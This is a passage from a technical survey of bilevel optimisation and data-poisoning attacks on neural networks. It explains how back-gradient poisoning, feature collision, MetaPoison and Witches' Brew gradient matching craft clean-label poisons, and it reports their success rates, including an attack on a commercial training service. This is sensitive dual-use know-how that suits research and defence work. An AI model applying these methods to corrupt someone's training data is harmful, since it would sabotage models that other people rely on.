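Zhang and colleagues therefore require second-order stationarity, which means that the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature. This requirement excludes the hilltop. Their algorithm, PROBE, runs ordinary gradient descent on the inner problem until the gradient is small, then moves y a short random distance. If y was at a saddle or on a hilltop, further descent usually reduces the loss well below its earlier value. If the loss hardly falls after a set number of steps, PROBE returns to the point before the random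 move and accepts it. In the example, descent after a small move away from y = 0 leads to one of the valleys at ±√2. The hypergradient there is 1, so x moves down from 2 towards 1.5.

PROBE then has to compute a hypergradient even if H has no inverse. It adds a small number μ to the diagonal of H, solves the resulting system by conjugate gradients, and reduces μ as the search proceeds. In the two-weight network, where any a and b with a + b = 1 satisfy the equation, this gives values close to a = b = ½, the smallest such change in the weights. Zhang and colleagues bound the error that μ introduces, but only where H itself has an inverse.

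The error measure combines the squared length of the adjusted hypergradient with the inner tolerance. It provably falls at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of outer steps. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction under this bound therefore takes about 316 times as many outer steps. The number of inner steps per outer step also has to grow, so the total number of inner steps rises by a factor of about three million. The experiments use fixed settings instead.

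The proof assumes that F, its gradient, and the gradient and Hessian of G all change at a limited rate. The two-variable example meets these conditions only on a bounded region, and ReLU networks violate them at their kinks. The proof also assumes that every saddle is strict, meaning it has at least one direction of negative curvature. Adding one more layer to the smallest network violates this assumption. The loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² has zero gradient and no curvature at the origin, yet small positive weights lower it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such saddles can occur in deep networks, but say that ruling them out would require derivatives that take too much computation. A local minimum in the wrong valley also passes their test, so the test doesn't solve the problem of jumps.

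### What the experiments with PROBE support

In the main experiment, the inner problem is to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on a mixture of good and poor responses. The outer problem is to choose how much weight each group gets, to lower the loss on good validation responses. Fine-tuning trained only a small set of added parameters. Zhang and colleagues gave each method 20,000 iterations and ran it five times. PROBE divided its iterations into 100 outer steps with 200 inner steps each.

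Of the four competing methods, two failed to converge on the outer problem and two reached much better solutions. PROBE did better still and took the least time. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PROBE's random moves with plain gradient descent, the inner loss looked better but the outer loss was worse. They attribute PROBE's advantage to escaping saddle points.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. A run stuck at a saddle should have a higher inner loss than one that escaped, but the losses are comparable only if both runs ended with the same data weights. According to the paper's comparison, the two competitors that did well have no mechanism for escaping saddles. PROBE was also the fastest method in a second test, on handwritten digits, where the inner problem was convex and therefore had no saddles. PROBE worked well on these tasks, but its advantage may come from something other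 than escaping saddles.

### What convergence proofs assume

Most proofs that a bilevel method converges make one of two assumptions about the inner loss. Strong convexity requires G to lie above each of its tangents by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from the point of contact. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which *Escaping the Variance Trap* (2026) describes as a relaxation suitable for deep learning, requires only that

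½‖∇G‖² ≥ μ(G − G*),

where ‖∇G‖ is the length of the gradient in the inner variables, G* is the lowest value of G for the given outer choice, and μ is a positive constant. Under this condition the gradient can vanish only at a global minimum. The function may still be nonconvex and have many minima.

For the smallest two-layer network, the left side is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²), so the condition holds wherever w₁² + w₂² is at least μ/2. With μ = 2, this region includes the whole curve of minima and excludes only the points less than one unit from the saddle. The condition therefore reasonably describes training that stays away from saddles. It fails for Zhang and colleagues' example because the hilltop at y = 0 is stationary.

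If G is smooth and satisfies the PL condition, weights whose training loss is within δ of the lowest value lie within √(2δ/μ) of some minimum. The condition doesn't determine which minimum, and this can decide whether a poisoning attack succeeds. *Adaptive Algorithms for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under PŁ Conditions* (2025) notes that without strong convexity the hypergradient may not exist, so its proofs need further assumptions.

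Ordinary convexity of the lower-level objective G is not enough either, because the reduced objective may then have no stationary points, according to earlier work cited by Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*. They study uniform convexity, which lies between ordinary and strong convexity. It requires G to exceed each of its tangents by at least a constant multiple of the distance from the point of tangency, raised to the power p. Strong convexity is the case p = 2.

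One of their examples has p = 4, with G = y⁴/4 − y sin x and F = y³. The best response satisfies y³ = sin x, so the reduced objective is sin x. This is smooth everywhere, even though the second derivative of G in y is zero at the best response whenever sin x = 0. So the hypergradient can exist even where the Hessian is singular. But their bound on the number of gradient and curvature evaluations grows as ε^(−5p+6), where ε is the tolerance, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 16 for p = 2 and about 16,000 for p = 4. The result does not cover deep networks, because their training loss is not convex.

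### How bad a smooth bilevel problem can be

Bolte and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, the reduced objective can be any lower semicontinuous function defined on a closed set, even if F and G are infinitely differentiable. A function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point is never above the limit of its values nearby, so at a simple jump it takes the lower value.

The construction for a function f defined everywhere starts with the points on or above its graph, which form a closed set. A theorem by Hassler Whitney guarantees a smooth function h that is zero exactly on that set. Let the inner party choose y to minimise h(x, y)², and let the outer party minimise y. Every y from f(x) upwards is then equally good for the inner party, and in the optimistic formulation it picks the lowest, which is f(x).

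The reduced objective could therefore be the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere. It could also be the Cantor staircase, which rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search would almost certainly stay at its starting point.

Restricting F and G to polynomials excludes the strangest cases but still allows jumps. Even if the inner problem must also be convex, any function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, with jumps between them, is still possible. These results concern what is possible in principle and do not show that training a network on real data produces anything like a Cantor staircase.

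### "There exists" and "there exists, for all"

Complexity theory studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with its size. It deals with yes-or-no questions, so an optimisation problem is restated as the question of whether some choice achieves a value below a given threshold. A question belongs to the class NP if it has the form "there exists u such that C(u, v₀) holds", where v₀ is the input and a computer can check C quickly.

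The class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, contains questions of the form "there exists u such that, for all v, C(u, v) holds". Even given a candidate u, one must still check that C(u, v) holds for every v. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers expect Σ₂ᵖ to contain problems strictly harder than anything in NP.

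| Problem | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Does an allowed change to the input exist that changes the network's answer? | NP-complete |
| Robust training | Do permitted weights exist such that, for all allowed changes, the answer stays the same? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Polynomial bilevel problem | Do x and y exist with F(x, y) below a threshold such that, for all y′, G(x, y) ≤ G(x, y′)? | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

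Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove the two results about networks in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. For evasion, they start from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. They build a ReLU network with one input for each variable and start the attacker at the point where every input is ½. The attacker may change each input by up to ½, to any value from 0 to 1. Values above ½ count as true and all others as false. The network outputs class 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula, and class 0 otherwise or at the starting point. An attack can then succeed only if the formula has a solution, so an exact attack that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3SAT quickly.

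The proof for robust training splits the variables of a Boolean formula between the defender and the attacker. The defender's weights, each 0 or 1, set one group of variables, and the attacker's input sets the other. The network changes its answer if the combined assignment satisfies the formula. To make the network robust, the defender needs weights that keep the formula false however the attacker sets the second group, and deciding whether such weights exist is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

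This result depends on restricting the weights. If the defender could choose all of them freely, setting every weight to zero would produce a network that gives every input the same answer, which is perfectly robust but useless. The theorem includes a rule for which weights are valid, and in the proof that rule makes the problem difficult. In practice the need for accuracy also excludes the constant network, but the theorem has no explicit accuracy requirement.

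Marro and Lombardi also show that a defence can make the attacker's problem harder. Their defence, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on every input it receives and flags the input if that attack succeeds within a chosen radius. An attacker who is allowed a larger radius must then find a changed input that fools the network and has no nearby point that the network classifies differently. This is a "there exists, for all" problem, and it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The defender must solve an NP-hard problem for each input.

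For polynomial bilevel problems, Bolte and colleagues start from the question of whether a range of consecutive whole numbers contains one that no subset of a given list of positive whole numbers adds up to. For the list 1, 2, 5 and the range 3 to 6, the answer is yes, because no subset adds up to 4. For the list 1, 2, 4 and the same range, the answer is no. In the bilevel version, the outer party writes a number S from the range in binary, and the inner party searches for a subset that adds up to S, with a loss of zero if it finds one. The outer objective can fall below zero only if the range contains an S that no subset adds up to. The polynomials have degree at most five, and the proof uses the optimistic formulation.

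### Whether nonconvexity forces researchers to use heuristics

Bilevel problems can be hard to solve exactly even without the nonconvexity that deep networks introduce. In a bilevel linear programme, F, G and all the constraints are linear, so each party's problem is easy on its own, yet the combined problem is NP-hard. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove that it remains NP-complete even if the outer party chooses only one number between 0 and 1.

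The proof turns the outer number into a list of true and false values, using an inner problem whose solution gives the number's digits in base 3. For example, 10/27 is 0.101 in base 3, so the inner party responds with 1, 0, 1, meaning true, false, true. As the outer number varies from 0 to 1, the responses include every possible assignment. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ assignments, and finding the best number means finding one that satisfies a formula.

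Sugishita and Carvalho also show that a local optimum of this problem can be found in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a given solution is globally optimal is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no satisfying assignment. An outer party may therefore reach a good solution quickly but have no practical way to tell whether a better one exists.

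Nonconvexity makes the inner party's response harder to check. In a linear inner problem, a short list of numbers called multipliers is enough to prove that a response is optimal, and in a smooth convex problem without constraints, a zero gradient is enough. Neither check requires comparing the response with every alternative, so the "for all" disappears from the question. In a deep network, a zero gradient does not prove that a response is optimal, as the hilltop example showed.

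Whole-number variables have a similar effect. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* that linear bilevel problems with integer variables are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, settling a question that had been open for more than 40 years. The result holds even when the number of outer variables is fixed. If the number of inner variables is fixed instead, the problem becomes NP-complete, or solvable in polynomial time when the variables are continuous. By analogy, the best poisoning attack may be hard to find even when the attacker controls only a few numbers. It might be easy to find against a small learner, but deep networks have millions or billions of inner variables.

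Researchers also cannot always rewrite the two levels as one. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) points out that Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems almost certainly have no compact equivalent as a single-level linear problem with integer variables. For the class of problems it studies, this remains true when the two parties have directly opposed objectives.

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that no fast method solves every instance, unless widely held conjectures are false, but they don't show that a typical instance is hard. Training the smallest two-layer network, for example, is a nonconvex problem but an easy one, because gradient descent with small steps reaches a global minimum from every starting point except those on the line w₁ = −w₂. Marro and Lombardi say that they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely training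 is to produce them.

They nevertheless suggest that the gap between NP and Σ₂ᵖ helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences, and note that "there exists, for all" formulas are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary ones. This is plausible, but they also list simpler advantages for attackers. An attacker can study a finished defence and needs only one input that works, whereas the defender must protect a large part of the input space without losing accuracy. In their measurements on small networks, heuristic attacks came within a few per cent of the exact answer on average, even though the problem is NP-complete.

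## Differentiating through training steps: a failure in 2017 and a success in 2020

The exact hypergradient formula requires a zero training gradient and an invertible Hessian H, conditions that deep network training rarely meets. An attacker can avoid both requirements by computing how the weights after a fixed number of training steps depend on the poison. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so the chain rule gives this dependence even when the loss is nonconvex. Researchers call the technique unrolling because it treats the training steps as one long computation and differentiates through them.

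In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues used unrolling to attack all the layers of a deep network together, and the attack had no significant effect. In 2020, *MetaPoison*, by Huang, Geiping and colleagues, unrolled only two training steps at a time and made deep networks misclassify chosen images in 40–90% of attempts.

### Running training backwards

Suppose the victim takes T steps of gradient descent with step size η:

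w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇w G(x, w_t).

A small change in the poison x affects w_{t+1} directly, through the gradient in this step, and indirectly, through the weights from which the step started. If H_t and M_t are the second derivatives from the exact formula, taken at w_t, and I is the identity matrix, then

dw_{t+1}/dx = (I − ηH_t)(dw_t/dx) − ηM_t.

Working forwards with this equation requires a table with one entry for every pair of a weight and a pixel. For a network with 450,000 weights and a poison of 784 pixels, that is about 350 million entries. Working backwards requires only two lists of numbers, r and g. At the start, r is the gradient of the validation loss F at the final weights, and g is zero. Then, for each training step from the last to the first, the attacker updates

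g ← g − ηM_tᵀr, and then r ← r − ηH_t r.

At every stage, r is the sensitivity of the final validation loss to the weights at that point in training, and g is the poison's total influence through the steps covered so far. At the end, g is the hypergradient. As in the conjugate-gradient shortcut, neither update requires the full matrices.

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) give the example of a network whose weights occupy about 1 GB and change tens of thousands of times during training. Storing all of them would take tens of terabytes. Back-gradient optimisation avoids this by running training in reverse and recomputing the weights along the way.

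For plain gradient descent, the reversal that Muñoz-González and colleagues use is only approximate. Each training step subtracted the gradient at the earlier weights, but the attacker doesn't have those weights yet, so the algorithm adds back the gradient at the later ones. With the loss w²/2 and a step size of 0.1, for example, 60 training steps take w from 1 to about 0.0018, and 60 reversed steps bring it back only to about 0.55. In a network, where the curvature varies with the weights, the backward pass may therefore evaluate H_t and M_t at weights that training never reached.

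Maclaurin and colleagues reverse a different procedure, gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of past gradients called the velocity. With exact arithmetic, this is reversible because the velocity determines the last move. On a computer, however, each step multiplies the old velocity by a number such as 0.9 and rounds off the last digits. Reversing a step divides by 0.9, which over 100 steps can magnify a rounding error almost 38,000 times. They found that plain reversal failed completely, so they stored the lost digits. With a factor of 0.9, this still took 200 times less memory than storing the training history.

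They also applied the method to training data. They started with ten blank images labelled 0 to 9 and adjusted the pixels until a model trained on them did well on 10,000 validation digits. A poisoner follows the same gradient in the opposite direction to make the model do worse.

### The attack of 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked small models. Their spam dataset had 4,601 emails, each represented by the presence or absence of 54 words, and their malware dataset had 1,079 programs, each represented by 400 yes-or-no features. Each run used 100 training examples, 400 validation examples and up to 20 poisons, which started as copies of training points with the labels flipped. The attack differentiated through 80 to 200 training steps, depending on the model.

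When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error in spam filtering rose to about 30% for two linear classifiers and about 25% for a network with one hidden layer of ten units. On the malware data, the small network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. Poisons made against one linear model worked about equally well against the other and did some damage to the network, but poisons made against the network did much less damage to the linear models.

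The method also worked on handwritten digits when the victim was a logistic regression model with ten classes and 1,000 training images. Adding less than 6% poison almost doubled the error. In a second attack, meant to make the model classify 8s as 3s, less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. Such a network applies the same small filters across the image. To keep the test manageable, they used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and ten poisons. They optimised the poisons one at a time, in two passes, and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%.

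They concluded that deep networks seem more resilient to very small amounts of poison, at least in this simple case. But a weak search could also explain the result. The poisons made against the network were visually indistinguishable from their starting images, so the search had barely changed them. Ten almost unchanged images with wrong labels are close to ten random label flips, which also had no substantial effect on the network. More harmful images may have existed further from the starting images.

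Poisons made against logistic regression, which did change visibly, were also completely ineffective against the network. This is weak evidence that the network was harder to poison, because nobody had optimised those images for it.

### Feature collision

Before MetaPoison, the main way to poison deep networks was a shortcut that leaves out the victim's training altogether. *Poison Frogs!* introduced it under the name feature collision. A network's features are the numbers in its second-to-last layer, and the last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary in the space of those features. To have a target image t classified as a dog, the attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog and looks for a poison p that minimises

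‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where φ computes the features and β sets the balance between the two terms. The distance from b stays small, so a person would still label the poison as a dog. The features of p meanwhile move towards those of t. As *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) explains, retraining rotates the boundary to put p among the dogs, and t may end up on the same side because it is close to p. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the poisons carry labels that look correct.

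The attack works only if the attacker knows φ and retraining hardly changes it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) handles an unknown φ by combining the feature distances from several networks, scaled so that no single network dominates. This does not help if the victim trains from random weights, because the features then form during training and the collision may not persist.

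### Two steps ahead on 24 networks

Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem but gave up on simulating the whole training run. In their method, the attacker takes a partly trained surrogate network with weights w₀ and trains it for two steps on data that includes the poisons:

w₁ = w₀ − α∇w L(w₀; D with poisons),
w₂ = w₁ − α∇w L(w₁; D with poisons).

They then measure how far w₂ is from giving the target t the wrong label a, and differentiate that loss back through both training steps to the poisons' pixels. They adjust the pixels slightly against this gradient and project the poisons back into the allowed set, which has a perturbation bound of epsilon = 8 and permits a small additional colour shift.

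Poisons made with a single surrogate fit that network's weights at one point in its training and fail on a newly initialised network. Huang and colleagues describe this as overfitting. The description is apt because 500 CIFAR-10-sized poisons contain about 1.5 million adjustable pixel values, enough to exploit the peculiarities of one network. The victim's training run will differ, so its hidden units will respond to different patterns.

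The attack therefore uses 24 surrogates at staggered stages, from untrained to nearly the end of the chosen range, and averages the target's loss over all of them. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch (one pass through the data). In the published algorithm, this ordinary training uses the original images, so the poisons enter only the two simulated steps. A surrogate that reaches the end of the range restarts from new random weights. The poisons thus have to work at many stages of training and from many starting points.

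The crafting loss remains a rough guide to the final result. In a test with frogs as poisons and an airplane as the target, the average loss after two training steps fell from about 9 to 4 and levelled off after 25 rounds. It never fell below zero, which would have meant that the target was misclassified, yet many victims trained on these poisons did misclassify it. Two steps cover only 250 images, while a victim takes about 80,000 steps, so small effects can add up. The poisons also kept improving for up to 200 rounds, long after the crafting loss had stopped falling.

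### Results on CIFAR-10 and a commercial service

Huang and colleagues first compared the two attacks on a victim that fine-tunes a pretrained network, the setting feature collision was designed for. MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images. Feature collision needed more poisons and worked only if the attacker blended a faint copy of the target into each one. MetaPoison did not need this blending, and its poisons did not collide with the target in feature space.

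Training from scratch was the harder test. For each combination of class pair and architecture, the attack targeted ten images, and six victim networks trained on each set of poisons. An attempt succeeded only if the victim gave the target the attacker's chosen label. With a poison budget of 1% of the training set, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of attempts across three architectures and two class pairs. Feature collision failed at every budget. Validation accuracy hardly changed until the budget reached 10%.

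Success varied greatly between target images, even within one class. Changes in the victim's training settings mattered less. With the standard settings, poisons made on a small convolutional network succeeded in 95% of runs. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped its training images, the rate fell to 76%.

The next table gives the success rates when the attacker and the victim use different architectures, again with 1% of the data poisoned.

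| Poisons made on | Victim: small convolutional network | Victim: ResNet20 | Victim: VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

An attacker who knows that the victim uses VGG13 would do better to make the poisons on either of the other networks. The allowed changes to the images were the same in each case, so the search on VGG13 failed to find much better poisons that were within those limits. Huang and colleagues suggest that the reason may be VGG13's lack of batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network and may have helped the search on the other two.

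They also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains image classifiers without revealing the architecture or training method. Poisons made on ResNet20 succeeded in more than 15% of cases at budgets as low as 0.5%. The test used only 20 models, two for each of ten target birds, so that rate means a handful of successes. Still, the result shows that the attack can work when the attacker knows almost nothing about the victim's training.

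Making 500 poisons took about six hours on one GPU. Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, compared with a reported 12,000 for feature collision, although they exclude the initial training of the surrogates.

### Which parts of the method matter

Huang and colleagues tested the components separately. Poisons made on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success rose with the number of surrogates up to about 24, then levelled off. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. That effect is less certain, because chance could produce a nine-point gap if each figure comes from about 100 victims.

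The search also gave consistent results, even though the crafting problem is nonconvex. Six sets of poisons made with different random seeds, each tested on 300 victims, produced almost identical distributions of the target's loss.

Consistent results need not be optimal, however. When Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and kept 500 of them, those 500 worked better than 500 made directly from the same images. The direct search had therefore missed a better solution every time. Huang and colleagues also drew their poisons from a larger set in the experiments with different budgets.

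### Whether a less exact gradient works better

Huang and colleagues argue that unrolling only two steps has benefits beyond reducing computation. They give three reasons: the error from leaving out the other steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept, numerical errors grow with every extra step, and a rough gradient prevents the poisons from overfitting.

The claim about exponential shrinkage comes from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They run the inner optimisation for T steps but backpropagate through only the last K. If the training loss is strongly convex with curvature at least α, and the step size γ is small enough, the hypergradient error is at most a constant times (1 − γα)^K.

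How fast this shrinks depends on the curvature in the flattest direction. The two-weight network with a small penalty had a curvature of 3.98 in its steepest direction and 0.02 in its flattest. With a step size of 0.25, close to the largest the theorem permits, 1 − γα is 0.995. Near the minimum, the last two steps would capture about 1% of the response in the flattest direction, and capturing 90% would take about 460 steps. Without the penalty, the curvature in that direction is zero and the bound does not apply.

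Shaban and colleagues also cover losses that are strongly convex only near the last training steps, but the bound then contains the factor 2^(T−K+1). For T = 100 and K = 2, this factor is about 6 × 10²⁹, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. In their experiment with a deep network, the error fell exponentially when a penalty kept the weights close to chosen values, but not without it, which confirms that curvature matters. The standard MetaPoison experiments use no such penalty.

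MetaPoison also differs from the theorem in its forward pass. The theorem assumes that the inner problem runs to the end with the outer choice in place, and that only the backward pass is shortened. MetaPoison's surrogates train on clean data and then on the poisons for only two steps, so the forward simulation is short as well. Shaban and colleagues compared shortening only the backward pass with shortening both, in a task where a network learns new characters from one example each. Training for 50 steps and differentiating through the last one gave 97.7% accuracy, while training for a single step gave 96.6%.

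The difference can be much larger in other problems. Wu, Ren and colleagues used unrolling to choose learning rates for neural networks in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018). Even when they looked 100 steps ahead, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude, because the rate that helps most in the short run can be poor for the whole of training.

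Huang and colleagues cite Maclaurin and colleagues on numerical error. The severe rounding problem in that work comes from reconstructing old weights by running training in reverse, and an attacker who unrolls a dozen steps can store the weights instead. Maclaurin and colleagues also report a more relevant difficulty at high learning rates, where tiny changes early in training have chaotic effects later. The exact gradient then gives little information about the objective beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

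Even well-behaved training can make a longer unrolling temporarily worse. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, showed for quadratic losses that the error in the derivative can grow at first while the weights themselves steadily improve. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis to any smooth training procedure in which each step shrinks the distance between two weight settings by at least a factor ρ < 1. After k steps, the error in the derivative is at most

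ρ^k × (initial error in the derivative) + kρ^(k−1) × Γ × (initial error in the weights),

where Γ depends on how smooth the training step is. The factor kρ^(k−1) first grows and then shrinks. For ρ = 0.99, it peaks at about 37 after 100 steps. The cause is that the early derivatives come from weights far from the solution.

Running the first s steps without differentiating through them multiplies the second term by ρ^s. This supports leaving early steps out of the differentiation, but the attacker still has to run them. Mehmood and colleagues give an example in which cutting the differentiated steps from 500 to 400 frees enough computing time to extend training from 500 steps to 800. The benefit comes from a more accurate derivative, so it does not suggest that a less accurate one is better. The theory assumes that training ends at the same solution from every starting point, which is not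 true of deep networks.

*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) provides the evidence on overfitting. In its experiment, the outer party learned a 256-by-256 matrix using only 300 validation examples. Solving the inner problem more exactly improved the validation result but eventually made test accuracy worse, because stopping early had limited how closely the outer party could fit those examples. Poisons can overfit a surrogate in a similar way. But the inner problem was strongly convex and had an exact solution, so this experiment did not test whether short unrolling helps poisons transfer between deep networks.

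The most direct evidence is MetaPoison's test of different numbers of steps. One step produced poor poisons, two to nine steps gave similar results, and twelve did slightly better, so a longer unrolling never clearly hurt within this range. Huang and colleagues recommend two steps because two are nearly as good and take less computation. Their data support that recommendation better than they support the argument that a rough gradient is preferable. The improvement from one surrogate to 24 was much clearer than any from shortening the unrolling.

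### Why the two experiments are hard to compare

Huang and colleagues contrast their two training steps with the 60 to 200 that they attribute to the earlier attack on deep networks. But Muñoz-González and colleagues report those numbers for their linear models and their network with ten hidden units, and give no figure for their convolutional network. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

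| | Muñoz-González and colleagues, convolutional network | Huang and colleagues, training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the overall error | Give one image a chosen wrong label |
| Labels of the poisons | Wrong | Correct |
| Poisons and training images | 10 and 1,000 | 500 and 50,000 at a 1% budget |
| Search | One poison at a time | All poisons together |
| Networks used to make the poisons | One | 24, with restarts |

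The share of poison is about the same, but MetaPoison has 50 times as many images to adjust and can coordinate them. Its goal is also much easier in one respect, because a targeted attack has to move a single image across a class boundary, while an indiscriminate attack has to change the model's answers on many images that have little in common.

Huang and colleagues also tested the indiscriminate goal, by replacing the target's loss with the average loss over random batches of held-out images. With two steps, 24 surrogates and regular restarts, the attack raised the error by only a few percentage points. They suggest that so many images place too many constraints on the poisons. MetaPoison disproved the idea that deep networks trained from scratch resist clean-label poisoning, but left open whether a small amount of poison can seriously lower their overall accuracy.

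## Matching gradients instead of solving the inner problem

MetaPoison needs a lot of computation because it uses 24 surrogate networks. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as almost 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack, Witches' Brew, needs only one trained network with fixed weights and simulates no training steps. In their tests, it succeeded about twice as often as MetaPoison.

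### The replacement

The attacker is not allowed to add the target image t to the training set with the wrong label a. But an image affects training only through its gradient, so other images can cause the same mistake if they produce a similar gradient. The attacker therefore alters a few correctly labelled images until their combined gradient resembles the one that t with label a would produce.

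Let g_t be the gradient of ℓ(w; t, a) in the weights, and let g_P be the sum of the poisons' training gradients. The lengths of these gradients vary greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues match only their directions. They minimise

B = 1 − (g_t · g_P)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_P‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

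The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, freezes its weights and selects some training images from class a. Over 250 steps, they adjust the pixels of these images to reduce B, bringing the images back within the perturbation bound after each step. Each adjustment requires the mixed second derivatives of the training loss, as in the exact hypergradient formula, but no inverse Hessian. It uses only the poisons and the target, so the attacker does not need to know the rest of the training set. Feature collision requires just as little computation, but it compares only features, whereas B depends on the weights of every layer.

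### One training step in two dimensions

Suppose the network has two weights, currently (0, 0), and the attacker's loss is

A(w) = ½[(w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ − 4)²].

The attacker's loss is 12.5, and its gradient g_t is (−3, −4), which has length 5. Before the attacker changes it, the poison image has the training gradient (2, −1). The cosine between the two gradients is −2/(5 × √5), or about −0.18, so B is 1.18. If the victim takes a step of size 0.5 against the training gradient, the weights move to (−1, 0.5) and the attacker's loss rises to about 14.1.

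Now suppose the attacker alters the image so that its gradient becomes (0, −2). The cosine is 8/10, so B falls to 0.2. The same training step moves the weights to (0, 1) and reduces the attacker's loss to 9. The match is imperfect because the poison never moves the first weight towards 3.

A step can also be too long. With a step size of 5, the second weight overshoots to 10 and the attacker's loss rises to 22.5.

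### What the descent proposition proves

Geiping and colleagues generalise this example in a proposition. Let g be the victim's whole training gradient, γ the angle between g and g_t, and α the victim's step size. Let K be the largest rate at which g_t can change as the weights move. If A is bounded below and

αK < β × cos γ × ‖g_t‖/‖g‖

for some fixed β below 1, then a step of gradient descent on the training loss also lowers A. (The main text prints the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof has it this way round.) In the example, K is 1 and the right-hand side is 2β, so the proposition guarantees a decrease for step sizes below 2. The loss in fact decreases for any step size below 4, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

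The proposition also states that if the cosine stays above some positive constant from some point in training onwards, the gradient of A tends to zero. The victim would then reach a stationary point of the attacker's loss without ever computing that loss. This also requires that the victim's steps do not shrink too fast. For example, suppose a single weight w starts at 1, the training loss is w²/2 and the attacker's loss is (w + 1)²/2. With a step size of 0.5, the two gradients have the same sign at every step, and the attacker's loss falls from 2 towards 0.5. But training converges to w = 0, where the gradient of the attacker's loss is still 1. Alignment therefore lowers the attacker's loss, but training may finish before the loss falls far enough to change the target's class.

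The proposition depends mainly on the assumption that the gradients stay aligned at every weight vector the victim visits, but the attacker optimises alignment at only one weight vector, taken from a different network. The attacker also aligns only the poisons' gradient, while the proposition concerns the gradient of all the training data. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 128 images contains about one poison on average.

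The proposition therefore explains why the attack could work but does not show that it will. The evidence for lasting alignment is a measurement by Geiping and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, once on clean data and once on poisoned data, and averaged the cosine over the batches in each epoch. Early in training, the average was positive in both runs. Later it turned negative in the clean run, so ordinary training was undoing the mistake, but it stayed positive in the poisoned run.

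### Making the poisons survive a different training run

Victims usually crop, shift and flip their training images at random (data augmentation), which can destroy a gradient match that depends on exact pixel values. Geiping and colleagues therefore apply a new random transformation to the poisons at every step of the search and differentiate through it. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget and epsilon = 16.

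| Augmentation while making the poisons | Augmentation by the victim | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

Making the poisons on eight networks without augmentation gave 78.75%, so random transformations of the images replaced a much more expensive ensemble.

Because B is nonconvex in the pixels, the attacker also runs the search from eight random starting perturbations and keeps the poisons with the lowest B. The restarts raised the success rate. Stopping the search after 50 steps instead of 250 reduced it to 40%, so solving the replacement problem poorly does weaken the attack. Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions reduced success to 61%, although this version worked better on very narrow networks.

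### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Geiping and colleagues compared attacks on ten randomly chosen targets, with eight newly initialised victims for each. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, MetaPoison in 42.5%, feature collision in 1.25%, and its refinement, Bullseye Polytope, in 3.75%. On a small convolutional network with a larger perturbation bound, Bullseye Polytope reached 79% and gradient matching 86%. The advantage of gradient matching over feature-based methods therefore depends on the victim.

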